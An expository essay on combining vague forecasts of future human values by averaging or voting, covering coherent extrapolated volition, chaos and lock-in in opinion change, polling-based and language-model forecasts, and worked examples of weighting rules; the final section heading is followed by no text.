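# Aggregating approximate forecasts of future human values by averaging or voting

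## The question and where it comes from

Some proposals in ethics, and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), let a decision depend on values that nobody holds yet. A planning authority might ask what the inhabitants of a region will care about a century from now. The designer of a very powerful AI might instruct it to do what people would want after they had learned and thought much more. Both require a forecast of values, which will usually be vague, covering many possible courses of cultural development of varying probability that end in different and sometimes opposed values. Since nobody can act on all of these values at once, the forecaster has to combine them into one guide for action, and the obvious methods are averaging and voting.

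A value system is anything that ranks or scores options for a person or a society, such as a utility function, a simple ranking or a set of moral judgements. A predicted future is one possible course of cultural development, together with the value system people hold at its end. A value forecast is a probability distribution over the value systems of the predicted futures.

### Extrapolated volition

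The problem took its present form in a debate about what a superintelligent machine should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A and his volition is B. The helper finds the volition by imagining what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

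Working out what a person would want is easier when they are only missing facts. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people from him. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after learning more, thinking longer and growing in ways they endorse. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, names three directions for the extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge and self-control.

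Yudkowsky also gives an example that requires much more extrapolation than the one with the boxes. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a safe AI. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that versions of Fred that differ only by quantum chance would probably end up writing different AIs, so extrapolating even one person far enough can yield several answers.

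Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone alive. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It then acts where those wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it should not interfere with their pizza toppings, because their tastes would still differ. Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that could produce a better one to replace it.

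The clause about growing up together matters most here. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include other people, because people form their values by living and arguing with one another, and not to model the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. But such an extrapolation has to follow something very like a history, including its chance events.

### Spread, muddle and distance

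Yudkowsky introduced three quantities for what can go wrong in an extrapolation, and called them ad hoc.

Spread is his word for an extrapolation that has several probable outcomes. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. Only the last of these is spread. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, from facts that nobody knows, or from a computation too large to carry out. (The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses another word, fuzziness, for ambiguity about someone's values that no further knowledge would remove.)

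Muddle is self-contradiction within an extrapolated volition. If you would refuse a banana if you got one, but complain indignantly if you didn't, your volition about bananas is muddled. A perfect forecast would describe the contradiction more exactly but would not resolve it.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the volition would be incomprehensible to you.

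All three are reasons to give an extrapolated volition less weight in present decisions, but they count less against its warnings than against its positive instructions, because a warning needs less agreement behind it. Yudkowsky supposes that our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

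In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that when the probable outcomes conflict, the AI should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. If spread and muddle together grow too large, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He kept to this view afterwards. In a remark reproduced in the LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolated volition, not that the volition is guaranteed to be coherent. Where there are several attractors (end states towards which the extrapolation may settle), he says the AI should keep acceptable paths to them open.

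Waiting is good advice when delay does little harm. But sometimes every available choice, including delay, rules out something that people in one of the predicted futures would have valued. Someone facing such a choice needs a rule for weighing the predicted futures against one another, and the advice to keep options open doesn't provide one.

An older version of the same wiki entry, LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, overstates what Yudkowsky wrote when it says he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, a claim that others have repeated. He did exclaim that the essay was already obsolete, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. But the fault he had found was that he had confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He corrected this by moving the rules about how much agreement justifies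 how much influence from the starting procedure to the pleasant world. Spread and muddle remained problems for any extrapolation. Arbital still presents CEV as the thing to do with an extremely advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident they can align it, and advises against trying it on a first one.

### From a single endpoint to a distribution

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, questioned the clause about growing up together in *The Mutable Values Problem in Value Learning and CEV* (4 December 2023). He was writing mainly about value learning, a design in which an AI has the goal of arranging the world according to human values and studies people to find out what those values are. He starts from the premise that human values are mutable. Genes fix part of them, and upbringing, schooling, religion, fashion and argument shape the rest, which is why French and American attitudes to food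 differ so much. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, also begins a longer argument from the premise that values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values and warns that AI systems increasingly affect both.

If values change, working out a CEV based on what people would want after growing up further together requires predicting how their values will change. Dearnaley thinks, for several reasons, that nobody can predict a single endpoint.

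Cultural development is a nonlinear system, and he expects it to be chaotic on several timescales, so that small disturbances sometimes grow into large differences. The Lyapunov time of such a system is the time in which a small error typically grows by a fixed factor (about 2.7). Predicting one Lyapunov time further ahead therefore requires a starting description that is more precise by the same factor. He argues that predicting more than a few Lyapunov times ahead would take more computation than any computer the civilisation has could perform.

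The system to be predicted would also contain advanced AIs, whose decisions and discoveries would help shape the culture. An accurate forecast would have to reproduce those discoveries in advance. Dearnaley doubts that anyone could do this much faster than real time, because if such an AI could be simulated far faster with the same resources, people would simply use the simulation instead. Broad technical trends are sometimes predictable, but the details may not be. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was a good prediction for decades, but it couldn't be used to predict which chip designs would succeed.

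Dearnaley allows that a culture whose technology had stopped changing could settle into one or more stable states. He thinks it more likely that societies keep changing without ever quite repeating themselves, as fashions do. In that case the forecaster can hope for something like a climate forecast, which gives the range where the system tends to stay but little information about where it will be on a given day.

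He concludes that the best available forecast is "a fuzzy approximate distribution of possible future values", reaching only some distance ahead, and that some averaging or voting is then needed to make it coherent again. He adds that it may be worth looking first for clusters of predicted futures with similar value systems. These could arise where development passes near a bifurcation, a point where small differences lead a society down different paths. He does not know what to do with such clusters, but he suspects that if a sensible compromise between them existed, the paths would quite possibly not have split.

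This argument relies on the general behaviour of complex systems and includes no measurement of how fast values diverge. In the summary that introduces his sequence of posts, *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, Dearnaley claims to show that the system will always be computationally intractable. That seems stronger than the argument supports, and stronger than he needs. The problem of combining outcomes arises whenever two or more conflicting outcomes are still probable at the date that matters for the decision. Yudkowsky had already conceded this in 2004, when he wrote that no one could perfectly extrapolate humanity in advance. Dearnaley goes beyond him by proposing to combine the outcomes, which Yudkowsky wanted to leave open.

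### Two ways to be incoherent

Dearnaley writes that the values have to be made coherent "once again", which is accurate because they are combined twice. People inside any one predicted future will disagree, so somebody must first combine their wishes to get a value system for that society. The forecaster must then combine the value systems of the different predicted societies, at most one of which will exist.

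The two operations are easy to confuse because both produce percentages. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition. The 99% is the AI's confidence in its forecast, while the other two figures are shares of people. Confusing them causes no trouble in his case, since nearly every probable outcome contains the same large majority. But suppose there is an even chance that 80% of people will favour the proposition and an even chance that 80% will oppose it. Expected support is then 50%, which suggests an evenly divided society, although both possible outcomes have a large majority on one side.

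A forecast can be incoherent because the futures it predicts conflict with one another, even though each may hold an orderly set of values. It can also be incoherent because the values within a single predicted future conflict. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a pattern that behavioural economists have produced in experiments. No numerical scores can represent these preferences, because the score for onions would have to be higher than itself. A future society's values might be circular in the same way. An averaging rule would then have no numbers to average, even if the forecaster knew for certain that this future would come.

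Yudkowsky calls conflict between possible futures "spread" and circular preferences within a single future "muddle". A forecast can have either without the other. Better prediction may reduce spread, but it may just as easily reveal muddle that a coarser forecast had hidden.

### Scores and orders

The methods available for combining value systems depend on how much information the value systems contain. An ordinal ranking only puts the options in order from best to worst. Cardinal utility is a score that also shows how much better one option is than another.

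Gambles are one way to give strength of preference a meaning. Suppose somebody ranks three options X, Y and Z in that order. If she scores them 10, 6 and 0, she would rather have Y for certain than toss a coin between X and Z, because the toss is worth 5 to her and Y is worth 6. If she scores them 10, 1 and 0, she would rather toss the coin. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so a ballot that records only the ranking would not show the difference.

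Cardinal scores, like degrees of temperature, have an arbitrary zero and unit. Doubling all of one person's scores, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change her choices. If a forecaster adds her scores to another person's, the extra 50 still makes no difference, because it raises every option's total equally. But doubling her scores gives her preferences twice the weight, which can change which option has the highest total. Before adding, the forecaster must therefore choose a normalisation, a rule for putting the utilities of different value systems on one scale.

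CEV leans towards taking into account the strength of people's preferences, which rankings alone don't show. Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a simple majority vote, and that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Arbital applies this to animals: few people in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

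### An invented example

The following case is invented, and the numbers are chosen to be simple. A government must decide today what to do with a large tract of land. It can leave the land wild (W), allow a mixture of reserves and villages (M), or settle it fully (S). The government wants to be guided by the values of people a century from now, and its forecasters' predicted futures fall into three clusters.

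| Cluster | Share of predicted futures | W | M in version A | M in version B | S | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | W, M, S |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | S, M, W |
| 3 | 15% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | M, S, W |

The shares are probabilities. In 45% of the predicted futures, society as a whole scores the options as cluster 1 does, which is different from 45% of a future population loving wilderness. The table also gives the government two things that real forecasters would have to work to obtain: each cluster has a consistent value system, with no circular preferences, and the scores are on a common scale, so a 10 in one cluster counts as much as a 10 in another.

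Versions A and B differ only in how people in clusters 1 and 2 feel about the mixed landscape, their second choice. In version A they find it tolerable, and in version B they find it nearly as bad as losing altogether. Every cluster ranks the three options in the same order in both versions, so a method that uses only rankings must treat A and B alike.

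## How far ahead values can be predicted

In the land example, the shares of 45%, 40% and 15% were given, but a real forecaster would have to estimate them. She could extend trends from past surveys, or find out what makes an opinion spread and make predictions from that. More ambitiously, she could build a model of a society, run it many times from slightly different starting points, and count how often each value system appears at the end.

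Dearnaley sketches something close to the ambitious version. He would start from the world just before superintelligent AI, make many small and apparently insignificant changes, follow each altered history forward, and drop the histories in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future. He offers this as a way to steer an AI, not as a forecasting method, and it is hard to see how anyone could carry it out. He expects a related proposal, which also needs simulations of future cultures, to be computationally intractable.

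The philosopher John Danaher introduced the term "axiological futurism" in 2021 for the study of how values will change. Buhler, in *Predicting what future people value*, calls the subject tractable. He thinks it ill-informed to assume either that future values will resemble ours or that nobody can predict them. His research agenda includes searching the historical record for good predictors of values and working out which values a process such as space settlement would favour. Most of this research remains to be done. The evidence so far comes mainly from sociology and opinion polling, and it covers decades at most.

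### Why small errors grow

Forecasting errors don't all grow in the same way. If a forecaster misjudges a steady trend by half a percentage point a year, she will be 5 points out after ten years and 10 points out after twenty. In a chaotic system the error multiplies. The discrepancy at any moment causes a further discrepancy in proportion to its own size, which then does the same. While the error is small, it follows the formula

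error after time t = starting error × e^(t/T)

where e is about 2.718 and T is the Lyapunov time.

A standard example from mathematics starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4 × x × (1 − x), which can be done on a pocket calculator. The two sequences below start from nearly equal values of x.

| Step | Starting from 0.3000 | Starting from 0.3001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
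| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |

The gap between the two sequences doubles at each step on average, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.4 steps. By step 12 the second sequence no longer helps predict the first, even though the calculation is deterministic. The gap stops growing only because both numbers have to stay between 0 and 1.

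The same formula can be rearranged to give how far ahead a forecaster can predict. This horizon is the Lyapunov time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest error she can tolerate to her starting error. Suppose, for illustration, that public opinion in some country had a Lyapunov time of ten years, and that a forecast stopped being useful once it was 20 points out. She could then predict 30 years ahead with a starting error of 1 point, 53 years ahead with an error of 0.1 points, and 76 years ahead with an error of 0.01 points.

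Predicting another 23 years ahead requires measuring opinion ten times as precisely, which takes a hundred times as many interviews. A random sample needs about 10,000 people to measure opinion to within 1 point, about a million to get within a tenth of a point, and about 100 million to get within a hundredth. By then, errors from misread questions and careless answers would outweigh the gain in precision.

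Dearnaley describes prediction beyond a few Lyapunov times as an exponentially hard computation. This conflates the difficulty of computing a forecast with the difficulty of measuring the starting state. In the number example, the arithmetic hardly gets harder, because each further step requires only one more binary digit in the starting value, but that digit is difficult to obtain. Forecasting a society further ahead would require describing people and their circumstances in ever finer detail and then modelling all of that detail, so the computation would grow too. His practical conclusion still holds, but a faster computer wouldn't help a forecaster who lacked the measurements.

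### Weather and climate

It is possible to predict how often the number sequence will fall in a given range over a long run, even though a rounded starting value is not enough to predict its value at step 100. The sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Almost every starting value leads to the same percentages, so errors that ruin the forecast of a single step don't affect them. For example, the sequence that starts from 0.3001 falls in the same ranges equally often as the one that starts from 0.3000, but in a different order.

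A climate can be predictable in this sense even when the weather is not, and Dearnaley hopes the same is true of values. An accurate climate forecast can have its peaks at the edges rather than near the average, which matters for anyone combining predicted values. In the example, the long-run average of the sequence is 0.5, the middle of the region it visits least.

However, a climate forecast depends on the rule staying the same. If the multiplier in the example drops from 4 to 3.2, the sequence soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and the old percentages no longer apply. Dearnaley expects technology to change rapidly for some time after superintelligent AI arrives, so the rule that governs cultural change would also change during the forecast period. Climate scientists face this problem too, but they know much of the physics of how changing conditions affect the climate,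 while nobody has equivalent knowledge about cultures.

Human biology might stay fixed. Nearly all healthy people get hungry, and most adults have a sex drive, whatever their culture. Dearnaley assumes that the genes behind such dispositions have changed little in the 300,000 years or so since our species appeared. If so, they put some limits on how human values can change. The limits are loose, since even hunter-gatherer societies with similar technology differ a great deal in culture. He thinks genetic engineering and merging bodies with machines could loosen them further.

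Chaos in culture is a plausible but unproven assumption. Dearnaley says that culture is clearly chaotic, and his main evidence is that fashions never repeat exactly. But a steady trend with random noise never repeats exactly either, and it isn't chaotic. To establish chaos, a researcher would have to show that histories which start close together separate at an exponential rate, and this requires either a very long record or the ability to run history again. The General Social Survey, one of the best records of American opinion, began in 1972 and had completed 35 rounds by 2024, which is far too few. The problem of combining predicted futures doesn't depend on chaos, however. It requires only that chance events can lead similar populations to different values, and experimenters have tested that on a small scale.

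### Running history more than once

The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so the experiment produced eight separate histories with the same songs, the same kind of people and the same starting conditions.

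A song's share of the downloads varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the group who chose independently. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore, and the outcomes became even less predictable. Quality, which they measured by a song's success among the independent listeners, had some influence in both experiments. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

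In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) adapted the design to study opinions closer to moral conviction than musical taste is. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and asked them whether they agreed with statements on 20 subjects, including a ban on cryptocurrencies, the teaching of great books, and robot lawyers. They used pilot tests to help choose statements on which people had few settled views. In two of the ten worlds, participants answered without any information about others. In the other eight, the colour of the text showed which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree.

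Among people with a strong party identity, seeing the colours raised the average gap between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans who agreed with a statement from about 10 to 29 percentage points. The direction of the gap was largely a matter of chance. On 13 of the 20 subjects, Democrats were the more favourable side in at least one world and Republicans in at least one other. In comparisons between pairs of the eight worlds, the party more in favour of a statement changed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

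The luck lay with the people who answered first. The positions of the first ten participants in a world correlated at 0.67 with the positions of everyone who came after them. The correlation with the answers of people who had seen no colours was much weaker. Macy and colleagues give it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. (The square of 0.43 is 0.18, so they may have reported the same result in two ways.)

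Another of their results matters more for forecasting whole value systems. The 20 statements form 190 pairs, and the answers to 129 of these pairs were clearly correlated in at least one of the worlds with colours. But the pattern of correlations in one world accounted for only 3% of the variation in another. People who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to be pessimistic about life in a hundred years in two of the worlds and optimistic in a third. Different opinions went together in each world, and participants who knew only their own world could easily have mistaken its combination for an ideology.

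There are reasons to discount this finding as evidence about real societies. The researchers chose subjects on which people had little basis for judgement, and they accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on matters such as abortion. When they reframed the task as a game in which participants first had to explain and predict the parties' positions, social influence weakened. The answers of people who had seen no colours then predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than those of the first ten movers (0.42).

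Differences of this kind may also not last. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt re-examined the music data and found that the worlds with social influence were drifting towards the results of the independent listeners. Macy and colleagues looked for a similar drift in their own data and found none, but their experiment's design made one unlikely. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few dissenters could not gradually wear down a lead. The researchers defend this as realistic because most people know which party backs a cause but few know the percentages. That seems fair for party politics, but less so for values that change within families or as the way people live slowly changes.

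These experiments are evidence of lock-in rather than chaos. In a chaotic system, small disturbances keep growing for as long as the system runs, so forecasts can reach only about the same distance ahead whenever they are made. With lock-in, chance matters a great deal while a question is new and much less afterwards. A forecast made before the question has tipped toward one answer should therefore have two peaks, one for each way it could go, while a forecast made shortly afterwards may need only one.

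### Opinions that gain ground

Many opinions that had settled have since changed a great deal, and in a fairly regular direction, so lock-in can't fully explain how opinions develop. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues have tried to explain which opinions change and how fast. Their main study, published in 2019, covers 44 years of American polling and, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, 74 issues.

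Liberals mostly judge moral questions by harm and fairness. Conservatives care about these too, but also give weight to authority, loyalty and purity. An argument from fairness can therefore change minds on both sides, while an argument from purity changes few minds among liberals. The researchers say a position has an argument advantage if people can defend it better than its opposite on grounds of harm and fairness. According to this explanation, whenever people discuss the issue, somewhat more of them switch towards that position than away from it, so support for it rises over the years among both liberals and conservatives. The larger the advantage, the faster support rises.

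On this account, opinion moved quickly in favour of gay rights because the case for them rests on fairness, while much of the case against them rests on authority and purity. Opinion has moved slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness. The 2019 paper found that the model's predictions closely matched the polling data.

If this is right, errors in a forecast can shrink as time passes, whereas in a chaotic system they grow. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that in every decade 20% of a position's opponents adopt it and 5% of its supporters abandon it. Support then moves toward 80% wherever it begins, because at 80% the two flows are equal. Two countries that begin at 10% and 40% are 30 points apart. After three decades the gap is about 13 points, and after a century it is less than 2. A forecaster who had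 badly misjudged the starting point would still get the later levels of support nearly right, so in this example the distant future is easier to predict than the path to it.

Fitting a model to past polls is easier than predicting new ones, so a later test deserves more weight. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) predicted how opinion had shifted between 2018 and 2020 before the survey data came out, and also made predictions up to 2030. They got the direction of the 2018 to 2020 shift right for two-thirds of the issues, or three-quarters excluding issues affected by singular events, whereas guessing would have got half. This is a modest success, but two years is a short time to test a theory of slow change. Real shifts over that period are often smaller than the noise in a survey, so the 2030 forecasts will be more informative.

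Some direct evidence also supports the mechanism. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

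The theory applies only if people are free to argue and are actually arguing about the issue, which is easy to overlook when extending it over a century. Strimling makes the second point in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*. A government that suppressed debate would stop the process, and so would a loss of interest. The theory also predicts which opinions will spread on the assumption that people will keep caring about harm and fairness roughly as they do now, but a forecast for the distant future would have to predict those basic moral concerns too.

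### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how opinions have changed, and might pick up regularities that no single theory covers. In the preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested this on the General Social Survey by giving a model the past results for a question and asking it to predict a later one.

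In his larger test, an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had to predict the 2024 answers to 16 questions from a 2010 baseline.

| Opinion | Survey, 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Abortion should be available for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Government spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
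| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Favours gun permits | 74% | 72% | 70% |

The average error across the 16 questions was 6.4 points. Repeating the 2010 figures would have given an average error of 9.2 points, so the model did better by a factor of 1.44. In his introduction, Ghenis claims a larger advantage, a factor of 2.2, over standard statistical methods such as extending a straight line. That is a different comparison, and only the 1.44 can be recomputed from his results, so it is the safer figure to rely on. He also reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 questions, but his table marks two of them as wrong.

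Even the smaller advantage probably overstates the model's ability to forecast. Its training data ran to September 2021, so it very likely included text about how American opinion had moved during 11 of the 14 years the model was supposed to predict. Ghenis acknowledges this risk. The model still mostly predicted too little change. On abortion, it predicted a rise of 2 points, while the survey found a rise of 16.

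His cleaner test used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The model had to predict the share of respondents who would say that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all". That share had risen from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance of a figure between 66% and 72%. The survey found 55%, so repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error.

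The survey method may explain part of the fall. Interviewers asked the questions face to face until the pandemic, the 2021 round mixed several methods, and people answered the 2022 and 2024 rounds mainly on the web, where they may admit views they would hide from an interviewer. But acceptance was still 61% in 2022. Most of the fall came between two rounds that used broadly the same method, so the change of method can hardly explain all of it. Acceptance has also fallen by 10 points since 2021 among people under 30, as steeply as in any other age group. This counts against the assumption that opinion on such matters moves in one direction as younger generations replace older ones.

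Ghenis calls this result a critical failure of the method, but elsewhere he treats the fall in acceptance as probably noise around a trend of nearly fifty years. Two or three survey rounds are too few to settle which is right. A general swing in opinion doesn't explain the fall, because support for abortion rights kept rising over the same years. The fall is also awkward for the theory of argument advantage, since gay rights were its best example of an opinion with a strong advantage. A temporary reversal is compatible with the theory, but another decade of falling acceptance would be serious evidence against it.

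When combining predicted values, the models' overconfidence is a bigger problem than their errors. Ghenis found that their 90% ranges contained the true answer only about 40% to 50% of the time, and the statistical methods he compared them with did no better. He then widened the ranges to fit the 2024 results and produced forecasts up to 2100. For five of the seven opinions he lists, the range for 2100 is as wide as the range for 2050, which implies that the second half of the century adds no uncertainty. The range for legal marijuana extends to 103%, above the possible maximum of 100%.

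Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Showing this will take time, because a fair test needs answers that people gave after the model's training ended, and the General Social Survey normally appears only every two years.

Ghenis suggests that forecasters should attach their predictions to conditions and not to dates, and ask what people would value if, say, everyone were materially secure and had time to deliberate. He finds a possible clue in the difference between rich and poor. In 2024, 67% of the highest-earning quarter of Americans accepted same-sex relationships, against 43% of the lowest-earning quarter. But he admits that education or city life may explain the gap as well as income does. Extrapolated volition also calls for a conditional forecast. The drawback is that no survey can ever check such a forecast unless the condition comes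 about. (He also denies that a predicted value has authority merely because someone has predicted it, which is a separate question.)

### The shape of the forecast

A forecast of values a century ahead should give a very wide range. Even for single questions over a decade or so, in one rich country with excellent records, the best-documented methods miss by 6 points or more and are overconfident. The evidence doesn't justify narrower ranges for more distant dates, except perhaps for opinions with a clear argument advantage in a society where people can still argue.

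An accurate range for a forecast of future support would often be lopsided. Once 90% of people hold a view, support can rise by at most 10 points but can fall by up to 90, so the less likely outcomes lie mostly below the best guess. Drawing the range symmetrically around the best guess ignores this and can produce impossible values such as 103%.

On some questions the forecast should have more than one peak. This can happen when a new controversy could go either way, as in the experiments with parallel worlds, or when it is uncertain which process will shape opinion. Suppose there is a 70% chance that open debate continues and brings support for some position to about 80%, and a 30% chance that a government suppresses the debate and support ends up near 40%. The expected level of support is 68%, but hardly any of the predicted futures are close to it.

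Separate forecasts for each question, however good, don't show which value systems are likely. Suppose two opinions each have an even chance of prevailing. They might always prevail together, or one might prevail only where the other fails, and the separate forecasts would be the same either way. With 20 such questions, there are over a million possible combinations. If real societies combine opinions as haphazardly as the participants in the experiments did, the opinions that go together today are a poor guide to which combinations are likely. Where deep moral concerns link the opinions, forecasters will have fewer combinations to consider and a better chance of finding distinct clusters.

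In the land example, the government assigned a 45% share to the lovers of wilderness, 40% to the lovers of settlement and 15% to the third cluster. No tested method could distinguish 45% from 40% a century ahead, or 15% from 5% or 30%. If swapping the first two shares changes the answer a combining rule gives, that answer depends on a difference the forecaster cannot measure.

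## Whether the spread is ignorance or indeterminacy

Even a forecaster with the right percentages would have to decide what they meant. When 45% of the outcomes point one way and 40% another, the spread may reflect her ignorance, in which case one outcome is right and more knowledge would reveal which. The matter may also be indeterminate, so that several outcomes remain equally legitimate even when she knows everything there is to know.

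Not knowing which side of a coin is up when it is under a cup is ignorance, because anyone can lift the cup and look. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) gives a colour patch between red and orange as an example of indeterminacy. No measurement of the patch's light, however precise, would settle whether it is red.

### A hundred introductions to population ethics

Armstrong's example of fuzziness comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians by wellbeing per person. Total utilitarians can therefore prefer a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living to a small, happy one, while average utilitarians prefer the small one.

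Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought seriously about population ethics. In a hundred simulations, she is introduced to it, each time with a reasonable but slightly different presentation, and then asked for her opinion. She endorses total utilitarianism in 45 of them, average utilitarianism in 15, and some compromise in 40. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing more to learn about her potential opinions. Whoever uses the results then decides what to call her actual opinion.

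Armstrong lists several ways to decide. One could round to the most common answer and treat her as a total utilitarian. One could put the three utility functions on a common scale and add them, weighted either 45, 15 and 40 or equally. Or one could keep the unequal weights but use a smooth minimum, which stays near the lowest score, so that a policy can't make up for a disaster on one theory by doing very well on the others. He considers all of these valid, because nothing in the case rules any of them out.

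They can lead to different decisions. In this invented example, a planner has to choose a population policy on the person's behalf, and each theory scores the policies from 0 to 10.

| Population | Total | Average | Compromise | Weights 45-15-40 | Equal weights | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge, lives barely worth living | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Large, fairly good lives | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
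| Medium, good lives | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Small, excellent lives | 0 | 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

A planner who rounds to total utilitarianism chooses the huge population. With weights of 45, 15 and 40, she chooses the large one. With equal weights or the smooth minimum, she chooses the medium one. Armstrong doesn't specify a smooth minimum, so the last column uses a common one, −ln(0.45e^−t + 0.15e^−a + 0.40e^−c), where t, a and c are the scores from the total, average and compromise theories.

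Armstrong distinguishes uncertainty, fuzziness and extrapolation desiderata, which are easily confused. Uncertainty is ignorance about the world, which knowledge can remove. Fuzziness is a way of handling ambiguity between categories that matter to someone's preferences, and it remains even with full knowledge. It can look just like uncertainty, since a very unsure person might also use a mixture of 45, 15 and 40. Extrapolation desiderata are the properties we want when we extend a person's few and partial judgements to cases they have never considered.

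He explains the last of these with a program that learns to recognise dogs from labelled photographs. Its designers make a choice about fuzziness when they decide how tightly to draw the boundary around the examples. They also have to decide when the program should disagree with the labellers. Someone might label a photograph of a friend as a dog because she is holding a sign saying that her captors will release her if he labels it that way. The program should learn that the friend is not a dog, but no list of labels contains the rule for such cases.

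The hundred simulations also depend on such a choice, because the designer had to decide which presentations were reasonable. If the designer added fifty more that opened with the best arguments for average utilitarianism, the shares would probably change, although nobody would have learned anything new about the person. Armstrong admits that neat weights on well-defined theories are an unrealistic starting point, since people begin with partial preferences and scattered examples of right and wrong.

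A commenter objected that a weighted mixture of utility functions may be useful for making decisions but can't also model how a person behaves. The table shows why. Someone who acts as a total utilitarian on 45% of occasions, as an average utilitarian on 15% and on the compromise theory on 40% will sometimes choose the large population, sometimes the small one and sometimes the medium one. An agent that maximised the weighted mixture would choose the large one every time. Armstrong replied that he starts from the partial models in people's heads, not from behaviour, which he thinks doesn't work. This answers the objection for his own method. The commenter had also asked why small differences in presentation should be blended and not treated as different circumstances with different answers. The designer still has to make that choice.

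### Endpoints without a referee

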